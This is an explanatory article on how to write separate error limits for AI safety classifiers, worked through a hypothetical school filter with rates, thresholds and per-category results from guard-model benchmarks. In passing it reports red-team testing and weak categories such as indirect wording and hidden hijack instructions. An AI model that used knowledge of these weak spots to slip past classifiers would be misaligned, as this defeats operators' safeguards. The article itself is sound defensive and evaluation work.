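# Setting separate error requirements for AI safety classifiers

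## What safety classifiers do and the two errors they make

A safety classifier is a model that judges whether a request to an AI system, or the system's answer, is harmful, so that the system can block, reroute or escalate the exchange. Companies that run chatbots place these classifiers around the main model, usually as smaller, cheaper models trained for this task. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) gives OpenAI's Moderation API and Meta's Llama Guard as typical examples. Both sort text into predefined categories, such as self-harm, hate speech and sexual content.

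A safety classifier can make two errors. It can let a harmful item through (a missed harm) or flag a harmless one (a false block). A missed harm may injure the user or somebody else, while a false block affects a person who asked for something legitimate. Because the errors affect different people, a requirement can limit each one separately instead of setting one overall score. Whoever deploys the classifier then has to decide what limit to set on each error, for whom, and how to check that it is met.

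### Where the classifier sits

An input classifier reads the request before the main model answers. An output classifier reads the answer, often while the main model is still producing it. An exchange classifier reads the request and answer together, which helps because some answers are hard to judge alone. For example, "Yes, most people would never notice" is harmless or alarming depending on the question.

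Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared these arrangements at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Human testers tried to defeat two systems, one with separate input and output classifiers and one with a single exchange classifier. They found 2.2 times fewer serious weaknesses per attempt in the exchange system, which used about 50% more computing. To reduce the computing needed, the same team added a probe, a very small classifier that reads the numbers the main model computes internally as it processes text. The main model produces those numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computing. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes classifiers of this kind that can stop an unsafe answer partway through, along with separate systems that look for patterns across several conversations.

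The classifier's position also affects what counts as an error. Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, studied models that take both images and text, and pointed out that a harmful request can lead to a refusal, a warning about the law, or a harmful answer. Suppose an input classifier blocks three harmful requests, one that would have led to each outcome. All three blocks are correct if the requirement is based on harmful requests, but two are false blocks if it is based on harmful answers, because the model would have responded safely to those two anyway.

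That safe response comes from the main model, which developers train to decline dangerous requests. The model writes the refusal as it would any other answer. A classifier is separate from the model and produces a verdict, and the operator can change how the system acts on that verdict without retraining the main model. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in a guide for developers, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, that Anthropic's programming interface reports both the model's own refusals and the classifier's interventions as a "refusal". Another field can name the classifier category responsible, but it is sometimes empty. A tester who only counts refusals will therefore attribute some of the model's own refusals to the classifier.

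The classifier and the model tend to miss the same harmful requests, so multiplying their miss rates can understate how many get an answer. If the classifier misses 10% of harmful requests and the model refuses 90%, only 1% would get an answer if the two erred independently. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) put each of 647 harmful requests into three wordings, from indirect to blunt, and sampled eight answers to each version from Gemma-4-31B-IT, an openly available model. Seven classifiers and probes then judged the same requests, each set to flag 1% of ordinary traffic. On indirectly worded requests, all seven caught those the model refused at 1.1 to 6.4 times the rate of those it answered. A requirement therefore has to specify whether its limits apply to the classifier or to the whole system. The rates defined below describe the classifier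 alone.

### What can follow a flag

When a classifier flags a request, the system can refuse it or, less severely, hand it to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the second approach. When the biology classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the system sends it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology and so less useful to someone planning a weapon. The response can differ by category within one product. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, some cybersecurity requests fall back to an older model, while the system blocks any attempt to extract the model's hidden reasoning. The same page notes that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that somebody else wrote can trigger a flag.

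A flag can also lead to an offer of help or a review by a person. When a conversation suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm, a classifier used by Anthropic brings up a banner with helplines and leaves the conversation open. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff read flagged conversations in context. They may dismiss the flag or ban the account, and the company notifies the police when they see an imminent and credible risk to others. If a teenager with a linked account shows signs of acute distress, the company may notify the parents.

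Schools combine several of these. *Student Moderations*, a help page from the school AI company MagicSchool, explains that a district chooses for each category whether the system only flags a student's message for review or also replaces the AI's reply with the district's own message. Signs of self-harm raise an urgent alert, which the company says a counsellor or administrator should address promptly. Insults and spam go to a teacher, who can review them later.

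These responses affect how serious an error is. A needless banner briefly distracts a student, while a needless call to a parent may do much more harm. The responses also affect what counts as catching a harmful answer. Bricken and colleagues explain that when a classifier stops an answer halfway, the text already shown stays on the screen. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point in the answer, and acknowledged that this may understate how often attacks succeed.

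### The school assistant and its table of outcomes

In a hypothetical school system, an AI assistant receives 100,000 messages a day. Of these, 1,000 are harmful, including 50 that concern self-harm. "Harmful" here means any message that calls for a response, including one from a student in danger, and does not imply blame.

The figure of 50 is realistic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages, also 50 in 100,000, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The company also estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but the school example counts messages, not users.

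The school's filter catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful messages and blocks 990 of the 99,000 harmless ones. Every message falls into one of four groups:

| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 caught | 100 missed | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 990 falsely blocked | 98,010 passed | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,890 | 98,110 | 100,000 |

All the rates come from this table. They differ in which numbers go on top and, more importantly, in which total goes underneath.

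| Rate | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate (recall) | Share of harmful messages that the filter flags | 900 / 1,000 | 90% |
| Missed-harm rate (false-negative rate) | Share of harmful messages that it lets through | 100 / 1,000 | 10% |
| False-block rate (false-positive rate) | Share of harmless messages that it flags | 990 / 99,000 | 1% |
| Pass rate (specificity) | Share of harmless messages that it lets through | 98,010 / 99,000 | 99% |
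| Precision | Share of flagged messages that are harmful | 900 / 1,890 | 47.6% |
| Accuracy | Share of all messages that it judges correctly | 98,910 / 100,000 | 98.91% |
| Flag rate | Share of all messages that it flags | 1,890 / 100,000 | 1.89% |
| Base rate | Share of all messages that are harmful | 1,000 / 100,000 | 1% |

The catch rate and the missed-harm rate always add up to 100%, as do the pass rate and the false-block rate, so a requirement can set a limit on either rate in each pair. A floor is the lowest catch rate or pass rate that a requirement allows. A catch-rate floor of 95% is therefore the same as a missed-harm limit of 5%. The school's filter would fail that floor because it misses 100 harmful messages a day and the floor allows only 50. Accuracy combines both errors into one number, and a filter that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 99%, which is higher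 than the school's filter achieves.

Precision is the figure a counsellor would notice. More than half of the flagged messages are harmless, even though the filter flags only one harmless message in a hundred. A supplier who promises "few false positives" could mean either that the filter flags few of the harmless messages or that few of the flagged messages are harmless.

The flag rate is also easy to confuse with the false-block rate. Cunningham and colleagues tested their final system for a month on real traffic and reported that it flagged 0.05% of all queries. In its summary of the work, Anthropic gives 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries. The two rates differ very little in absolute terms when nearly all traffic is harmless and the filter rarely flags anything. The gap is larger at the school, where the flag rate is almost double the false-block rate because nearly half the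 flags are correct.

Calculating the exact rates in the table requires knowing the correct label for every message. In practice, people read and label only a sample, so each rate is an estimate.

### Moving the threshold

Most classifiers produce a score, for instance between 0 and 1, and the threshold is the score at or above which the system flags an item. The operator can move it. Suppose that the figures above belong to a threshold of 0.5, and that two other settings would give the following results (the numbers are as invented as the school):

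| Threshold | Harmful messages caught | Catch rate | Harmless messages blocked | False-block rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 800 | 80% | 297 | 0.3% | 72.9% |
| 0.5 | 900 | 90% | 990 | 1% | 47.6% |
| 0.3 | 960 | 96% | 2,970 | 3% | 24.4% |

Lowering the threshold can only add flags. Some of the new flags are on harmful messages and some are on harmless ones, so the missed-harm rate falls while the false-block rate rises. As the threshold drops, each additional catch also brings more false blocks. Moving from 0.7 to 0.5 adds about 7 false blocks per additional catch, and moving from 0.5 to 0.3 adds 33. The harmful messages still missed at 0.5 score much like ordinary homework questions.

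Some operators accept many false blocks on purpose. The education charity Khan Academy tells users of its AI tutor, in the help page *Why did Khanmigo flag my conversation?*, that the system may flag appropriate content because it is designed to put safety first. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked, including a "safety margin" of questions that were very probably benign. In August 2026 it narrowed the margin, and biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Besides moving the threshold, the company rewrote the rules that define the category and retrained the classifier, which made harmless and harmful questions easier to separate. A better classifier can reduce both errors, whereas moving the threshold alone reduces one by increasing the other.

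A second check also eases the trade-off between the two errors. In the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, a probe screened all traffic and escalated about 5.5% of it to a stronger classifier, and the whole system refused 0.05%. The probe could use a low threshold because its flags led to another check, and only about one in 110 escalated queries was refused.

### Why precision depends on the base rate

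Suppose the school's filter moves to a district where only 100 messages in 100,000 are harmful. It still catches 90% of them, which is 90 messages, and still flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless ones, which is 999. Precision drops from 47.6% to 8.3%, although nothing about the filter has changed. In general, with a base rate π, a catch rate c and a false-block rate f:

precision = πc / (πc + (1 − π)f)

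The catch rate is calculated from harmful messages only and the false-block rate from harmless ones only, so neither depends on how common harmful messages are. Precision depends heavily on it. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. On a test set of half harmful and half harmless messages, the school's filter would have a precision of 98.9%, but its precision in the classroom would be much lower because harmful messages are rarer there.

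The catch rate and the pass rate hold steady only while the mix of messages within each class stays the same. Suppose that 800 of the school's 1,000 harmful messages are blunt and 200 are indirect, and that the filter catches 95% of the blunt ones and 70% of the indirect ones. It catches 760 plus 140, the same 900 as before. If students switch to hints, so that 200 messages are blunt and 800 are indirect, the same filter at the same threshold catches 190 plus 560, and the catch rate falls to 75% with the base rate still at 1%. The change can be larger in real classifiers. In Karne's experiment, Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the harmful requests in their blunt wording and 15% in their indirect wording, with the threshold fixed. Harmless traffic also changes. In a week when history classes study a genocide, more innocent messages will resemble threats, and the pass rate may drop. A requirement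 that sets a catch rate or pass rate therefore needs to describe the traffic it applies to.

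## How accuracy hides a failing category

Accuracy is a weighted average of the catch rate and the pass rate, and the base rate sets the weights. With a base rate π, a catch rate c and a pass rate p:

accuracy = πc + (1 − π)p

If a share π of messages is harmful, and the filter correctly judges a share c of the harmful messages and a share p of the harmless ones, its accuracy is πc + (1 − π)p. At the school, this is 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9891. Lowering the pass rate p by one percentage point lowers accuracy by 0.99 points, while lowering the catch rate c by one point lowers it by 0.01.

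This is why a filter that blocks nothing, at 99.0% accuracy, scores slightly above the working filter. A filter beats that score only if its correct flags outnumber its false blocks, which means a precision above 50%. The school's filter has a precision of 47.6%. Choosing a threshold by accuracy would also lead the school to the wrong threshold if it cares about missed harm. Accuracy is 99.50% at a threshold of 0.7 and 96.99% at 0.3, but the filter misses 200 harmful messages a day at 0.7 and only 40 at 0.3.

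Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, showed the same effect on real comments. They built a crude filter from the ten words that best predicted toxicity and ran it on about 1.7 million comments from news sites, of which 5.9% were toxic. At least ten people had rated each comment, and it counted as toxic if half of them rated it toxic. The filter's accuracy was nearly 95%, compared with 94.1% for removing nothing. It caught only 33% of the toxic comments, and 58% of what it removed was toxic.

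The problem also affects classifiers that monitor AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, asked seven models to predict whether an agent's actions would break a safety rule. Accuracy often stayed fairly high while the models missed many risky actions. When the models had to predict further ahead, several caught far fewer risky actions with little change in accuracy. Some of the less accurate models caught a steadier share of risky actions, so choosing the most accurate model could have resulted in a worse safeguard.

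### A whole category can fail unnoticed

Accuracy depends on how many harmful messages the filter misses, not on which ones. If all 50 of the school's self-harm messages are among the filter's 100 daily misses, it catches 900 of the other 950 harmful messages, or 94.7%. Its overall catch rate is still 90% and its accuracy 98.91%, the same as if it had caught 45 of the 50 self-harm messages and missed 95 others. This is an example of category collapse, in which the catch rate or pass rate in one category is near zero while the overall score stays high.

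Raising the minimum overall accuracy does little to protect a small category. If 50 of the 1,000 harmful messages a filter receives each day are about self-harm, a 95% minimum would allow it to miss all 50. To guarantee that the filter catches 90% of self-harm messages, the overall minimum would have to be 99.5%, which allows five misses in total. A separate 90% minimum for self-harm gives the same guarantee without requiring near-perfect accuracy on insults and spam.

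The pass rate for one subject can also collapse without changing the overall pass rate. If the filter blocked all 500 harmless questions from a sex education class and 490 other harmless messages, it would still block 990, and the overall pass rate would still be 99%. In a real case, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked, and that one subject accounted for most of the false blocks.

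### What the usual replacements still hide

People who know that accuracy is misleading often report another summary score instead. The table compares three filters: one that misses 10% of every category, one that misses the same total number of messages but catches no self-harm, and one that blocks nothing. To calculate the macro average, we assume that the school has five harm categories and that the second filter catches the other four equally well.

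| Score | Misses spread evenly | No self-harm caught | Blocks nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.91% | 98.91% | 99.0% |
| F1 | 62.3% | 62.3% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 94.5% | 94.5% | 50% |
| Catch rate, micro average | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| Catch rate, macro average | 90% | 75.8% | 0% |
| Catch rate for self-harm | 90% | 0% | 0% |

All the replacements expose the filter that blocks nothing. Only the macro average changes when self-harm collapses.

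**F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and catch rate. It equals (2 × correct flags) / (2 × correct flags + false blocks + misses). Because F1 adds the two kinds of error together, it doesn't show which one is the problem. A filter that caught 600 of the school's harmful messages and blocked 327 harmless ones would have the same F1 as the school's filter, 62.3%, but four times as many misses. F1 also changes with the share of harmful messages in the test set. On equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, the school's filter would score 94.2%.

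**Balanced accuracy** is the plain average of the catch rate and the pass rate, so it doesn't depend on the base rate, but a high rate can make up for a low one. A catch rate of 99% and a pass rate of 90% also average 94.5%, but that filter would block 9,900 harmless messages a day.

**Micro and macro averages** combine results from several categories. A micro average pools all the messages first, so large categories dominate, and the micro-averaged catch rate is the same as the overall catch rate. A macro average calculates the rate in each category and gives every category equal weight. This makes a small category count for more, but each category's weight shrinks as the number of categories grows. With 20 categories, a macro-averaged catch rate of 90% could mean 90% in every category, or zero in one and 94.7% in the rest. Long lists are common, and one of NVIDIA's safety classifiers uses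 23 categories.

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful message gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. AUROC is popular for comparing models because it needs no threshold. But it is an average over all harmful messages, so a low value for one category can have little effect on the total. If the AUROC is 0.5 for self-harm and 0.99 for the school's other harmful messages, the overall figure is still 0.97.

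AUROC also covers thresholds that nobody would use. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tested Meta's Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, an openly available Chinese model. On one set of tests, their AUROCs were close, at 0.913 and 0.897. But with false blocks limited to 10%, Llama Guard 4 caught 83% of the harmful cases and Qwen3Guard caught 69%. Even that limit is loose for a school, where it would allow 9,900 false blocks a day. Some commercial classifiers also return a verdict without a score, so a buyer can't calculate their AUROC.

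### What category-level tests have found

*GUARDSET-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains one of the most detailed breakdowns by category. It tests 19 safety classifiers on a benchmark, also called PolyGuard, that draws on more than 150 safety policies in eight areas. The education rules come from eight sources, such as California State University and guidance for American schools, and cover matters such as cheating, biased material and student privacy.

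Language models wrote the test messages. One prompt asked for text that broke a given rule, and another asked for a minimal rewrite that made the text harmless. Each message's label comes from the prompt that produced it, so if a model wrote something milder than requested, a classifier that rightly let it through could be marked as missing a harm. The harmless messages also closely resemble harmful ones, so false-block rates on this benchmark are probably higher than on ordinary homework questions.

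Google's ShieldGemma 2B caught no harmful messages in any category under three of the eight education policies. It flagged no harmless messages under those policies either, so it behaved like the filter that blocks nothing. Its false-block rate was zero, and its accuracy would be 99% in traffic with the school's base rate. Across the whole education area, it caught 1.2% of harmful messages.

WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, did much better on average but was uneven. The table compares its results under the policy of the College Board, which runs Advanced Placement exams in American schools, with those of IBM's Granite Guardian 3B. Granite Guardian had the highest average catch rate under that policy.

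| Category | WildGuard catch rate | WildGuard false-block rate | Granite Guardian catch rate | Granite Guardian false-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.4% | 18.4% | 83.2% | 21.6% |
| 2 | 52.1% | 19.0% | 87.6% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 61.3% | 11.3% | 95.2% | 32.3% |
| 4 | 40.0% | 20.0% | 87.8% | 25.6% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 10.0% | 43.3% | 6.7% |
| 6 | 74.2% | 41.9% | 100% | 41.9% |
| Average | 46.8% | 20.1% | 82.8% | 25.1% |

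In category 5, WildGuard flagged harmless messages slightly more often than harmful ones. The percentages imply about 30 messages of each kind, so the difference is probably a single message, but WildGuard still caught only about 7% of the harmful ones. In category 6, it caught 74% of harmful messages but also blocked 42% of harmless ones. A requirement that only checked averages would miss both problems. Granite Guardian's average of 82.8% also hides a category where it missed more than half of the harmful messages.

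Newer models also miss many harmful messages. Llama Guard 4, which Meta released in 2025, caught 22% of harmful messages on average under the guidance for American schools, and between 7% and 39% in individual categories, though its false-block rate was only 1.8%.

Other recent benchmarks report higher overall figures. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems on harmful requests and answers, and the best caught 93–96%. Its request set has 100 harmful requests in each of 11 categories and 300 harmless ones. Two of the researchers approved every request and left out borderline cases, which makes the labels more reliable but the test easier than real traffic. A system that caught 95% of the harmful requests would still miss 55 of the 1,100. If all 55 were about self-harm, it would catch only 45% of the requests in that category.

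In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) combined nine datasets into 32,460 examples with 15 harm categories. Three language models labelled every example, and people decided the 12,327 cases on which the models disagreed. The researchers trained several classifiers on part of the data and tested them on two held-out sources. Qwen3Guard-8B and Llama Guard 3 differed by only about three points in accuracy (81.5% and 84.8%), but their F1 scores for unsafe content were 36.9% and 66.1%.

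Mo and colleagues also tested whether each classifier could name the right category. Before any extra training, Llama Guard 3 correctly judged 70% of examples as safe or unsafe, but its macro-average F1 for naming the category was only 3.9%. A wrong category may not matter if the system refuses every flagged message, but at a school that sends messages about self-harm to a counsellor and insults to a teacher, a correctly flagged message could still reach the wrong person.

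### Why categories collapse

Training usually reduces the average error over all examples, so if very few of them concern self-harm, a classifier can get nearly all of those wrong with little effect on the average. Kang and colleagues suspect that training data underrepresented some of the risks on which classifiers did badly, but they didn't test this by changing the data. Their comparison of Llama Guard versions fits this explanation. Between the first version and the fourth, average F1 on Instagram's rules rose from 0.29 to 0.61, and F1 on misinformation rose from 0.05 to 0.69. The underlying models also changed, so more training data may not be the only reason. F1 on hate speech fell from 0.78 in the third version to 0.73 in the fourth, a drop that the rising average would have hidden.

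A classifier may use different harm categories from the organisation that deploys it. Google advertises four policy categories for ShieldGemma, and exam cheating is not an obvious fit for a general safety filter. Its zeros in education may therefore reflect what it was built for more than how well it does that job, but the school would still be unprotected.

Changing a classifier's instructions or retraining it can help. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Llama Guard 4 caught 83% of harmful cases with its own list of categories and 89% with the benchmark's list, under the same limit on false blocks. For hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI system, the benchmark's list raised the catch rate only from 49% to 52%. Training on the new categories had a larger effect in experiments by Mo and colleagues, where Llama Guard 3's score for naming the category rose from 3.9% to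 68.8%.

Some categories also need different rules, which a single model may struggle to combine. For example, an agent that deletes emails without permission breaks a rule even though the text involved is harmless. Mo and colleagues trained small specialist classifiers for five groups of harms and compared them with one general classifier of the same size. On agent safety, the specialist scored a macro-average F1 of 94.4% and the general model scored 80.6%. On non-violent misconduct, the specialist scored about a point lower than the general model.

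A classifier may give self-harm messages higher scores than ordinary messages but lower scores than violent threats, so one threshold may not suit both categories. Suppose that all 50 of the school's self-harm messages score between 0.3 and 0.5. The filter catches none of them at its current threshold of 0.5. But 97% of harmless messages score below 0.3, so the AUROC for self-harm alone is at least 0.97. The classifier can tell self-harm messages apart from most harmless ones, but the threshold is too high to catch them. Lowering it to 0.3 would catch all 50 but also wrongly block 1,980 more harmless messages a day.

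Alternatively, 40 of the 50 self-harm messages could score below 0.3. The lower threshold would then raise the overall catch rate to 96%, but the filter would catch only 10 self-harm messages, or 20%. It is therefore useful to check the scores of the missed messages first. If they are mostly higher than the scores of harmless messages, a different threshold may solve the problem. If the two sets of scores overlap heavily, the classifier needs better training data, clearer category definitions or replacement.

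### When a summary score is useful

Summary scores are a reasonable way to make a shortlist. Testing 33 systems in 11 categories produces 363 catch rates, not counting false blocks. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* ranks models by average F1 and then shows catch rates and pass rates separately, because F1 doesn't show where the errors come from. If one model has a higher catch rate and pass rate than another in every category, accuracy, F1 and the averages will all rank it higher.

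Often no model is best at everything, so the ranking depends on how the score weights each part. Artificial Analysis gives three test sets equal weight, so each of the 450 prompts in the smallest set counts about 11 times as much as each of the 5,083 in the largest. In Liu, Li and colleagues' *REALGUARD* (2026), the researchers' own 8B model had the highest mean F1 across harmful requests, harmful answers and refusals, at 84.9%. Qwen3Guard-8B, under its more lenient setting, averaged 84.5% but did better on requests, at 83.7% against 82.8%. A school that only needed an input filter might therefore prefer Qwen3Guard.

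Small samples are a stronger reason to combine categories. If a classifier's true catch rate is 90% in each of 20 categories of harmful messages, and a tester has 30 examples of each, there is about a 78% chance that at least one category will show a catch rate of 80% or less by chance. Ranking classifiers by their worst category would then mostly reflect luck, while the pooled result from all 600 examples would vary much less.

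A complete collapse is easy to detect even with few examples, so that argument doesn't apply to it. A classifier that catches half of all self-harm messages would miss all ten in a set of ten independently chosen ones only about once in a thousand tests. The school could therefore rule out the worst failures with a few dozen examples per category, though it would need far more to tell a 90% catch rate from a 95% one.

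## Choosing the categories and how strict each floor should be

A floor applies to a category, so whoever writes the requirement first has to say what counts as harmful and who will apply that definition to real messages. They can then decide which harms to measure separately and how many errors of each kind to tolerate.

### Deciding what counts as harmful

Two careful people can label the same message differently, and a floor is only as reliable as the labels used to check it. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, the dataset released with the WildGuard classifier. They agreed with 72.5% of the original labels, changed 15.2% from safe to harmful, and changed 12.3% from harmful to safe. A classifier that matched these annotators perfectly would be only 72.5% accurate against the original labels, so a 95% floor checked with those labels would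 mean little.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) traces such disagreements, in this case among language models acting as annotators, to three causes. Some annotators misapplied the task, for instance by marking a safe answer as unsafe because the question was unsafe. Better instructions should reduce these errors. In other cases, the policy lacked a rule for labelling an answer that declines to give some information and then explains how to search for it, so someone has to write one. The remaining disagreements were about values, such as whether factual information about sexual behaviour is acceptable, and the organisation has to decide those questions.

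At the school, counsellors are the obvious people to define and label self-harm, and teachers to do the same for cheating. Their definitions should include borderline cases, such as a student who asks for suicide statistics for a health project. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) offers some evidence that this helps. In its experiments, which covered 23 rules for what a coding agent must not do, explicit boundaries in the rules improved both catch rates and false-block rates. The researchers designed some of the wording comparisons after seeing earlier results and reused a test set, so the size of the gain is less certain than its direction.

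A clear policy helps only if the classifier can follow it. Several classifiers accept a policy written by the customer, but *SafePyramid* (2026) found that they did well only on the simplest of its three levels. They did much worse when rules depended on one another or when the policy used an unfamiliar framework. Checking one rule at a time is easier for the classifier but takes more computing. A school that writes its own categories should therefore test the classifier on them before setting any floor.

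### When a category needs its own floor

The most common reason to separate a category is the severity of a miss. Missing a message about suicide may lead to a death, while missing a piece of spam wastes a few seconds of a teacher's time. Another good reason is that the category needs a different response. A self-harm message flagged as an insult would go to a teacher instead of a counsellor, so the catch rate for self-harm should include only messages that reach the right person.

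A known weakness also justifies a separate floor, even for a moderate harm. The classifier in *Jev-Guard* (2026) judged 91.78% of cases correctly (73,415 of 79,987), but it flagged 54.31% of the safe examples in the content safety area. A buyer who knows this can set a pass-rate floor for that area instead of relying on overall accuracy.

Categories that differ in none of these ways can share a floor. The school might combine insults and spam because both go to a teacher and do similar damage. Every additional category needs its own labelled examples, which limits the number of categories.

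False blocks can also add up across categories. Suppose the school runs five filters, one per category, and each wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. The school would block 990 harmless messages a day if the filters all flag the same ones, and 4,950 if they all flag different ones. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* counts each harmless action once, however many rules it trips. A school can do the same and set one pass-rate floor for all the filters together, alongside a catch-rate floor for each category.

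The software also has to allow different settings for different categories. According to *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which describes a platform of that name, Qwen3Guard offers only a strict and a loose mode, so an operator can't be strict on self-harm and lenient on swearing. The OpenGuardrails platform lets the operator choose the categories and the threshold for each call, so an operator could apply a different threshold to each category by checking the same message several times.

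### Four classes of cyber request

Many computer security requests could come from either an attacker or a defender, so they are hard to sort into harmful and harmless. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic divided these requests into four classes and published how it intends to treat each one.

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all | Attackers gain far more than defenders |
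| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until the company can limit access to known good users | Professionals do this work daily, but it imitates an attack |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other available models can find | Allow many, but still block a large fraction as a safety margin | Use tends towards defence |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, security training | Allow | Little or no chance of abuse |

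The company also lists related topics that these classifiers don't cover, such as fraud and cheating in games. Separate classifiers handle some of them, and the company doesn't consider others harmful. A list of exclusions is useful in any requirement because, without one, a tester may count an unflagged fraud request as a miss by a classifier not built to catch fraud.

The scheme translates fairly directly into floors. Prohibited and high-risk requests need a catch-rate floor, and benign requests need a pass-rate floor. Low-risk requests are harder because the company wants to allow many of them but still blocks a large share. Suppose a filter receives 8,000 benign and 2,000 low-risk requests, and blocks 2% of the benign ones and 60% of the low-risk ones. Its false-block rate is 2% if only benign requests count as harmless and 13.6% if both classes do. Whoever sets the requirement has to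 specify which rate it limits, though a separate limit for low-risk requests would be clearer than using either rate.

The boundary between high and low risk partly depended on what other models could do. A request to find a software flaw was high-risk if no other widely available model could find that flaw. To label such a request, a labeller has to know what every competing model can currently do, and the right label changes as those models improve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a simpler division for Fable 5.1. The classifiers allow searches for flaws in source code but block them in compiled programs, because attackers often have no access to the source. A labeller can usually tell source code from a compiled program by looking at the file.

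The same document reports the two errors separately. For harmful requests, it gives a single catch rate for the prohibited and high-risk classes combined, which was 100%. A combined rate of 100% means that no category in the test was failing, but a lower one could hide a failing category. On defensive coding, Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less than Fable 5 but still more than two other current Claude models.

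### Weighing costs or capping an error

Once the categories are settled, there are two common ways to decide how strict to be. Cost weighting puts a price on each error and looks for the lowest total. Suppose a message has a probability p of being harmful. Letting it through costs p × c_miss on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p) × c_block. Flagging is cheaper when

p > c_block / (c_block + c_miss)

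Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the general rule: choose the decision with the lowest expected loss. If both errors are equally bad, the system should flag any message that is more likely than not to be harmful. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false block, it should flag any message with more than a 1 in 101 chance (about 0.99%) of being harmful.

That standard is so strict that, without any classifier, blocking every message would be slightly better than blocking none. One in 100 of the school's messages is harmful, so blocking every message would produce 99,000 false blocks, while blocking none would produce 1,000 misses, equivalent to 100,000 false blocks.

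The formula needs a real probability, and a classifier's score often isn't one. Between scores of 0.3 and 0.5, the school's filter has 60 harmful messages and 1,980 harmless ones, so a message in that range has about a 2.9% chance of being harmful. The school can avoid the problem by calculating the total cost at each threshold from labelled examples, counting a false block as 1:

| Threshold | Misses a day | False blocks a day | Cost if a miss counts 5 | Cost if a miss counts 20 | Cost if a miss counts 100 |
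|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 200 | 297 | 1,297 | 4,297 | 20,297 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 990 | 1,490 | 2,990 | 10,990 |
| 0.3 | 40 | 2,970 | 3,170 | 3,770 | 6,970 |

Of these thresholds, 0.7 results in the least total harm if a miss is less than about 7 times as bad as a false block, 0.5 if it is between 7 and 33 times as bad, and 0.3 if it is more than 33 times as bad. Governors who put the ratio at 50 and 500 would therefore both choose 0.3, while one who put it at 20 would choose 0.5.

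People who can't name a cost ratio can often say how likely a problem would have to be before they would act. Medical researchers use such thresholds in decision curve analysis. In the example in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. This implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy, because the odds at 20% are one to four. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* shows its results over a range of thresholds, since acting at 5% makes a miss count 19 times as much as a false alarm and acting at 30% only 2.33 times. A school could ask its counsellors how likely it would have to be that a message was a cry for help before they wanted to see it.

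Developers can also weight errors by severity during training. In *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, Ferzana (2026) gave simulated robot failures weights of 1, 5 or 25 according to severity. With a simple classifier, this raised the catch rate for severe failures from 85.1% to 98.5%, but it also raised the false-positive rate from 14.3% to 33.3%. When methods were compared at the same false-positive rate, the advantage was only 0.2 percentage points (98.6% against 98.4%). Most of the gain came from flagging more cases, which an operator can also do by moving the threshold.

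The Neyman-Pearson approach limits one error rate and minimises the other. *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020) describes it as choosing the classifier with the fewest false positives among those that keep the missed-harm rate within a set limit. With a catch-rate floor of 95%, the school would have to choose 0.3 from the three settings above. An operator can also do the reverse, as Karne did by fixing false blocks at 1% and comparing catch rates. An operator who chooses a threshold from a limited sample needs a further procedure to ensure that the limit holds.

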